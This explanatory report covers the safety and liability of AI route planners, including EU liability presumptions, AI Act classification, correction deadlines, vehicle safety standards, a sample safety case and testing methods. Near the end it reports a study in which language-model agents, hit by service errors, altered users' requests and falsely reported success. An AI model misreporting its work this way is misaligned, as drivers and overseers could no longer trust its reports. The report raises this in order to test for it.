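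A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that routes may be inaccurate would not be a complete defence. The company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use either. A recall, such as Waymo's for its driverless cars, counts as evidence about a product's safety but doesn't automatically establish a defect.

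Proving any of this against a software company is difficult, because the company holds the records. The directive helps the claimant in several ways.

| If this happens | The court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctions in normal use | The product was defective |
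| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that this defect typically causes | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the claimant would have to explain a machine-learning system | Whatever the claimant has shown to be likely |

The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

If a driver in France died at a missing bridge in 2028 while using a new navigation product, the family would have to show that the product's route crossed the bridge and that the driver was following it. A court could order the company to hand over the route it sent to the phone. The family might then argue that the route was an obvious malfunction, like the directive's example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. The family would not have to prove that anyone had warned the company, although an ignored warning would be strong evidence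 of what the public could expect.

The company could argue that the driver was careless. Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation for that reason, which is a more flexible rule than North Carolina's. The company could also try to prove that the most advanced knowledge available at the time would not have revealed the defect, but that would be hard when any neighbour could confirm that the bridge was missing.

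Blaming the supplier would not help the company much. If a defective component causes harm, the injured person can claim full compensation from the maker of either the component or the product, and the two makers can divide the cost between themselves. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce the company's liability when the product is defective. However, a product that repeated an authority's false notice might not be defective, because the public may not be entitled to expect an app to be more accurate than the authority. This argument is weaker if the company has its own evidence that the notice is wrong, such as hundreds of phones moving along the "closed" road.

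### Does the EU AI Act cover route planners?

The EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A consumer route planner probably doesn't fall into this category, though the Commission has not said so explicitly.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes examples of high-risk systems, such as one that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights, because it directly affects safety at the junction, and one that recognizes heavy objects on vulnerable bridges. The Commission does not class a system that analyses live traffic data to improve flow as high-risk, as long as it doesn't directly trigger changes in how the road is managed, because such a system offers insights without protecting anyone directly and traffic can function without it.

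A route planner on a phone resembles the analysis system more than the traffic light, because it advises drivers and the road authority can run the road without it. The category depends on what a system is intended to do, and a route planner is intended to guide its user, not to operate the road, even though one company's route advice can affect traffic across a whole city, as the ten-city experiment showed. A planner that a city connects to its traffic lights could be classified differently. These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which have a section on road traffic and were still in draft in September.

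Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the EU AI Act and delayed its rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), and those for the remaining systems start in 2028.

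The classification matters because a high-risk system must use training data that is, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and must cope with faults in its input. If planners are outside the category, these duties don't apply to them, so a claimant under the liability directive can't use a breach of the duties to have a court presume that the planner was defective.

### Should navigation companies face a deadline?

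A deadline would require a navigation company to act on a reported error within a fixed number of hours. The argument for a deadline starts with the contrast between the American and European rules. A state highway agency in a large American city has 10 minutes to report that a lane has reopened, but an app with many more users may keep showing the lane as closed without breaking that rule. The limits for states suggest that short deadlines are workable for organizations that know their roads, although we can't tell from the rule how often states meet them.

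A deadline can save drivers a lot of time on a busy road. If a false closure diverts 1,000 cars an hour and delays each driver by 10 minutes, drivers lose about 167 hours for every hour it stays up, or 2,000 hours in half a day. A two-hour deadline would cut the loss to about 330 hours. On a quiet road a deadline would save very little time, but it might have forced somebody to look at the two reports about the bridge in Hickory.

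In the EU, a fixed deadline could also make it easier to win a claim. A court can't readily tell whether a company that took three weeks acted "in a timely manner", but it can tell that the company missed a two-day deadline. If lawmakers made the deadline a mandatory safety requirement for the product, missing it would lead the court to presume a defect. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to meet it, even if regulators rarely checked.

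Google has publicly defended itself, as in Thuringia, by saying that it relies on several data sources, and it does depend on them. An app may have no official record to check a reported closure against, since EU authorities don't have to digitize their paper records. If a false closure keeps coming back from a supplier's feed, as may have happened near Perth, a correction deadline for the app alone would only make it fix the same error repeatedly.

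A company's dependence on outside data is a good reason not to punish it for receiving a false report. It is a much weaker reason for leaving the report in place after a council has complained, because the company decides how its planner uses the data. An American court dealt with a similar defence in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). A cargo plane had crashed in Alaska while its crew was using an approach chart that the publisher Jeppesen had based on a faulty government procedure. The court held that Jeppesen could be strictly liable for the chart even though the error was the government's. Courts have generally been less willing to treat books as products, and a road app lies somewhere between a flight chart and a book.

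Correcting maps quickly can also introduce errors. Suppose a company receives 100 complaints about false closures and 80 are right. If it marks every road as open within the hour to meet the deadline, 20 closed roads will appear open. Most of the drivers sent there will lose a few minutes at a barrier, but one of the roads may have no barrier to stop them. A company could also meet a badly written deadline by rejecting every report it had no time to check, or by making the reporting form harder to find.

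Given these problems, the company could be required to give a decision with reasons by the deadline, and to warn drivers immediately in the meantime, instead of having to make a correction within a fixed time. It would then not have to guess. Reports of danger could have the shortest deadline, followed by reports of a false closure on a busy motorway, which phone data can settle quickly. Disputes about quiet lanes would need longer, and the authority should then have its own deadline for answering the company. If a closure came from a supplier, the company should also have to get the supplier to correct its record, or the error will return with the next update.

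OpenStreetMap's volunteers could not guarantee an answer in an hour, and a small app that copies their map may have no staff to investigate a bridge. Limiting the duty to services above a certain number of users would avoid driving out such projects and apps, while still covering the services that can divert the most traffic.

To enforce a deadline, regulators would need to know when each report arrived. In the Hickory case, Google's emails showed those dates. For the false closures in Germany and Scotland, no published record shows when Google received the first complaint or what it did next.

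## How can an AI route planner be shown to be safe to rely on?

A developer can make a case that a route planner is safe enough for a stated use, although no test can show that it is safe everywhere. Engineers call this work assurance, and it combines evidence gathered before release, limits on how people use the planner, and monitoring afterwards. Several standards cover assurance for vehicles, and UN rules expected to take effect in January 2027 will require a safety case for driverless cars. Developers of phone navigation apps can use the same methods, but no comparable rule requires them to, and outsiders have no reliable count of the apps' failures.

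### What the standards require

The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, is the standard closest to the problem of bad data. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the designers specified a function badly or it performs poorly in some situations. Waymo's San Antonio car is an example, because its sensors detected the flood water and the software still drove on. A carmaker using the standard tests the known conditions that could trigger such a hazard and searches for others. For a route planner, those conditions would include a dead sensor recorded as zero and a closure notice that nobody withdrew.

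ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the machine-learned parts of a vehicle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine properties the standard sets out for data: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The developer writes requirements for the data, builds the data set, checks it against the requirements and in realistic use, and keeps it up to date after release.

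A data set with no blanks can still be incomplete. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a data set without night scenes, which is incomplete if the car will drive at night. By the same reasoning, traffic data without sensor failures is incomplete for a planner that will encounter them. The four models that Hamad and colleagues tested were all trained on data that was incomplete in this way. Traceability matters for road closures because a company that records the source of each notice can correct the feed as well as the map.

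The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers measuring and managing data quality for machine learning in any field. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), provides measures for accuracy, completeness, credibility, currentness (whether data is of the right age), timeliness and other qualities. Part 3 sets requirements for a data-quality management system, and Part 5, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers oversight by an organization's leaders.

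A completeness measure can overstate how much usable data a route planner receives. Suppose 1,000 speed readings are due and 960 arrive, but 50 of those are zeros from dead detectors. If the software counts every value received, completeness is 96 percent, although only 91 percent of the expected readings describe the road. The organization has to define a valid reading before the percentage is of much use.

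UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), from the American standards organization UL, sets out what a safety case must address for vehicles that operate without human supervision. The case must cover everything that materially affects safety, including services and infrastructure outside the vehicle, so it must cover a driverless car's road-closure feed and map updates. The standard's lists of points to consider are deliberately incomplete, and UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

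*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that carmakers combine these documents because ISO 21448 and the older standard for hardware and software faults are insufficient for highly automated vehicles. One reason it gives is that machine-learned systems behave probabilistically.

The UN rules are the only item here that will become law in many countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists their main elements: a safety management system; testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads; a documented safety case; and monitoring after release. The rules rely more on these elements than on pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March (according to GlobalAutoRegs). Any limit on a map's age would therefore probably have to come from the manufacturer's own safety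 case.

The forum adopted the rules in June 2026 under two agreements, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan and Britain, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the older agreement, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The United States belongs to the newer agreement, under which each country decides how much to write into its own law. A country that decides it can't adopt the rules must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

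| Document | Driverless car | Phone app | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Yes | No | 2022 edition in use, second edition at the working-draft stage |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, for AI inside the vehicle | Only as a reference | Marked for revision in February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Yes | Yes | Parts published in 2024 and 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Yes | No, because a person drives | Third edition, 2023 |
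| UN rules | Yes, for passenger and goods vehicles | No | Expected to take effect in January 2027 |

The first four documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. None of them fully covers a traffic forecast that runs on a company's servers. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a carmaker to consider how AI outside the vehicle could affect its safety, but doesn't govern how another company develops that AI. It can serve as a reference where no other guidance exists, as with a phone app.

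Another option for an app developer is the data safety guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers. The guidance isn't specific to vehicles and treats data as a possible cause of harm in its own right. Its opening example is a Qantas Boeing 737 with no mechanical fault that was nose-heavy on take-off from Perth, Australia, in 2014, mainly because of incorrect passenger data.

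### A sample safety case

A safety case applies to a particular use in a specified environment, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains. Suppose a road agency wants to use Mamba4Traffic, one of the models from the sensor-failure tests, to recommend motorway routes around San Francisco Bay. A minimal safety case might look like this.

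| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Forecasts are accurate enough to compare motorway routes during ordinary sensor failures |
| Assumption | About 8 percent of detectors are out at a normal moment |
| Evidence | The model's error stays within the limit until about 11 percent of detectors are silent |
| Limit on use | Above 11 percent, the planner switches to historical averages |
| Monitoring | Software counts silent detectors every five minutes |
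| Gap | The tests silenced detectors at random and measured the average error, not the route chosen |

Around San Francisco, Mamba4Traffic passes by three percentage points. DCRNN fails because its breakdown point is about 6 percent, and D2STGNN and Trafformer fail because theirs are about 4 percent. All four would pass around San Bernardino, where the lowest breakdown point is about 9 percent. Hamad and colleagues attribute the lower breakdown points around San Francisco to a stricter limit, which results from more variable traffic. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that passes in one region will pass in another.

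The case is weaker than it looks, because 8 percent is an average and the number of failed detectors varies. If each of the 307 stations failed independently 8 percent of the time, more than 11 percent of them would be down at once about 3 to 4 percent of the time. If the stations were instead in 31 groups of about ten, each sharing a cabinet or phone line that failed 8 percent of the time, the average would be the same. But four failed groups would be enough to pass the breakdown point, and at least four would be down about 23 percent of the time.

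To stay within the limit 99 percent of the time in the second case, the agency would need a model that tolerates about 20 percent of stations not reporting. None of the four models does in either region. The true requirement is probably higher, because clustered outages also degrade a model's predictions more than random ones do. The published test used only three random selections of sensors per failure level, which is too few to reveal a rare but harmful pattern.

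The agency can replace the assumed 8 percent with a figure from its own outage log. Hamad and colleagues also had to assume how often outages of different sizes occur when they combined their results into one score. They weighted each result by e^(−20ρ²), where ρ is the share of sensors that are out, so a 20 percent outage counts 45 percent as much as no outage. Flatter and steeper curves didn't change which model was most or least robust. But the curve is a guess about a typical network, and an operator could use its log to find out how often large outages happen.

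An average over the network can also hide a failure on one road. A cabinet fault that silences every detector on one motorway may affect only 3 percent of the network. The safety case's conditions would still be met, but the planner would have no valid readings for one of the routes it is comparing. The agency could fix this by counting silent detectors on each route separately and switching to averages for any route with too many.

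A limit on forecast error also doesn't protect against errors in the map, because a model could predict every speed perfectly while the planner sends a driver to a missing bridge. The road graph needs its own claim, such as "the planner removes a road within an hour of a credible report that it is impassable". The evidence would be the company's records of how long past corrections took to reach the live planner, including any that a later import reversed. The claim wouldn't cover missing bridges that nobody has reported, but inspection records or aerial photographs could help find some of them.

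If a phone app's developer argues that the driver will notice a hazard, it would need its own evidence that drivers do so in time. The Hickory crash and the studies of people following faulty directions show that relying on the driver is a weak protection, especially at night.

### A test programme

The developer can start by injecting faults into recorded data and running the whole planner on the result. The faults should resemble those in the outage log, such as a whole cabinet that stops reporting, zeros in place of blanks, a reading stuck at one value for an hour, or a feed that arrives ten minutes late with current time stamps. The same test should include map faults, including a false closure on a main road and a demolished bridge put back in the graph. For each fault, the developer records whether any check detected it, how long detection took and what the planner did in the meantime.

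Replaying past incidents tests combinations of errors that nobody would have thought to inject. The A9 closure in Scotland is a good candidate because the error returned after each correction. Engineers would feed the planner the notices and phone speeds in the order they arrived and check whether it ever treated the closure as doubtful. The replay's basic limitation is that the recorded speeds on the village road stop being realistic if the new planner would have kept drivers on the A9.

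Test data also has to be separate from the data used to build the planner, which is the independence property in ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour and colleagues describe research on two well-known driving data sets whose training and test parts often covered the same places. Accuracy fell significantly when researchers separated the places. Traffic data can have a similar problem. If a developer randomly assigns five-minute readings to training or testing, the model may be trained on 8:00 and 8:10 and then tested on 8:05, which is easy. Splitting by date avoids this. Engineers also can't use an incident to tune a closure check and then count the same incident as proof that the check works.

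An AI route planner should be scored on the routes it chooses. Regret, which is how much longer the chosen route takes than the best one, measures ordinary delay, but the developer should count routes over impassable roads separately.

Testing random trips is a poor way to find routes that cross missing roads. If none of 10,000 test routes crosses one, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300 (the upper limit of a 95 percent range is roughly three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a service that gives 10 million routes a day could send 3,000 drivers a day to missing roads. A better test is to request a trip between points on either side of every bridge that public records list as closed or demolished. A few thousand of these requests would reveal far more than millions of ordinary trips.

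The last stage before release is a trial in which the new planner runs beside the old one on live data, while drivers see only the old planner's routes. A short trial may not include any large faults. If a serious outage happens once a month on average, a four-week trial has about a 40 percent chance of including none. Since drivers aren't following the new planner's routes, engineers can safely corrupt its copy of the live feed to simulate such faults.

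A hidden trial can't show how traffic would respond if drivers followed the new routes. To learn that, the developer has to release the planner in stages and compare whole areas, as Google did when it alternated days in ten cities. Each finished trip gives the planner quick feedback by revealing the true travel time of the route taken, but the time on the rejected route stays unknown unless other vehicles drove it.

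Operators have published parts of such a programme, but no navigation company or road agency appears to have published a complete safety case for a route planner. Waymo described its general approach to safety cases in 2023. The Eastern Transportation Coalition's test in Atlanta is a good example of evidence about input data. AeroSense's day of live forecasts, for which the errors were published, is an example of a trial in operation.

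### Route planners built on language models

Some newer planners use a language model to interpret requests such as "a scenic route with a lunch stop". The main safety question is whether the language model also plans the route. In tests for *ChatPlanner* (2026), a public-transport planner, a language model with access to web search and routing services produced feasible plans 35 percent of the time. It sent malformed requests and ambiguous station names, and in one case reported an 80-minute journey as 23 minutes. ChatPlanner uses the language model only to interpret the request and handle the conversation, while a conventional algorithm plans the route. Of its 73 plans, 99 percent were feasible.

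*CRAFT* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes code to search the actual road network. With an open-weight model, the system answered 82 percent of 1,000 queries correctly, and most of its failures were code errors. It also recognized almost all of 50 requests that had no valid answer. When the same model planned from memory alone, 69 percent of its suggested stops had an address that Google couldn't confirm or that was far from the claimed place.

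These results favour leaving the route search to an algorithm with a real map, but they don't show that the system can cope with a wrong map. The algorithm can detect that a trip is impossible only if the map shows the break in the road. If a collapsed bridge is still on the map, the algorithm can return a route across it without raising an error.

A few tests do give language models incomplete or misleading information. In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), models planned paths on small grid maps with some unknown cells, 100 times per map. Each model could treat the unknown cells as either passable or blocked, but had to do so consistently. On one map, the goal was unreachable if the unknown cells were blocked, and GPT-5 correctly answered in 27 percent of runs that no path existed. The other runs weren't necessarily wrong, because a model that assumed the cells were passable could have found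 a path. But it is dangerous for a road planner to assume that a bridge is passable when its condition is unknown. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less reliable than GPT-5, and both models are now more than a year old.

*EgoPathBench* (2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on planning paths through scenes shown in a single image. After the model had planned 50 routes, the researchers asked it to judge each step of its own plans. It recognized 308 of 318 legal steps, but only 21 of the 59 that broke rules on clearance or obstacles. A checker that approves nearly every step can look accurate when most steps are legal, but it adds little protection. Although the test used images rather than road maps, the result is a reason not to rely on a model to check its own routes.

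*When Memory Lies* (2026) tests how stale information affects a language model that moves across a grid one step at a time, and developers of road planners could copy its design. The model always sees the current, correct layout, but its prompt may also include 64 stored notes about the layout, some of them out of date. The researchers compare a model with no notes, one with all the notes, one that first removes the notes it considers inconsistent, one with a separate detector for stale notes, and one given only the notes that are still correct. The last version shows how much a perfect detector could help. In a car, the stored map would take the place of the notes, and the cameras would supply the current view.

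A high score on a clean map can overstate how well a planner will work in practice. *Map2Route* (2026) tests planners on prepared maps of 40 scenes, which separates planning skill from map quality. When the researchers moved to real robots, mistakes in building the map became a major source of failure.

A language model may also hide a fault from the user. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) found that when a software service returned errors, agents often kept trying, changed what the user had asked for and then falsely reported success. If a closure service fails, a planner that behaves this way could tell a driver that the road is open. This would be fairly easy to test, because *MobilityBench* (2026) already tests route-planning agents on real users' requests with recorded replies from mapping services, so that every agent gets the same data. Researchers could replace some of those replies with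 errors, outdated closures or missing roads, and count how often the agent warns the user.

### Reporting failures after release

In the United States, companies that operate driverless cars have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. Outsiders can use the reports to see individual crashes and compare companies, though a fair comparison also requires the distance each fleet drives. The requirement covers only crashes, so Waymo's closed-lane incidents entered the federal record through the company's recall reports.

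The UN rules should fill part of this gap in countries that adopt them. Manufacturers will have to report critical and other significant occurrences, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The accompanying guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences (GlobalAutoRegs). Whether driving through an empty construction zone counts as critical will depend on those thresholds.

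Navigation apps have no equivalent duty in the United States, but Google publishes a log of outages for developers who build on its maps. The log lists a fault in live traffic data on 26 July 2026 that lasted 9 hours and 23 minutes, probably the one that removed the coloured traffic lines from Google Maps. The fault is also listed under Google's routing services, so it may have affected some route planners as well as the map display.

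Each entry in the log gives only a title, a date and a duration. On 11 March 2026, the day after Google Maps wrongly showed the A3 near Wiesbaden as closed, the log recorded a "potential issue" with routing that lasted 4 hours and 21 minutes. The entry doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the two events were related. The log is also designed to track services that stop working, so a planner that responds promptly counts as available even if it wrongly routes drivers around an open motorway.

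The OECD's incident monitor covers navigation apps, but it depends on press coverage, so it will miss most errors on quiet roads and any that nobody traced to the app. The software that labels its entries also applies the "AI incident" label loosely. For example, it labels the canal crash near Etawah an AI incident because the family was hurt after following Google Maps, although the cause is unclear. The OECD warns against presenting the monitor's information as its official view.

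The monitor is useful for finding cases to investigate and replay, but it can't measure a failure rate because it has neither a complete count of errors nor the number of trips. An app company has the trip count and the complaints, so it could publish how many false closures it corrected each month, how long they lasted and how many drivers they diverted.
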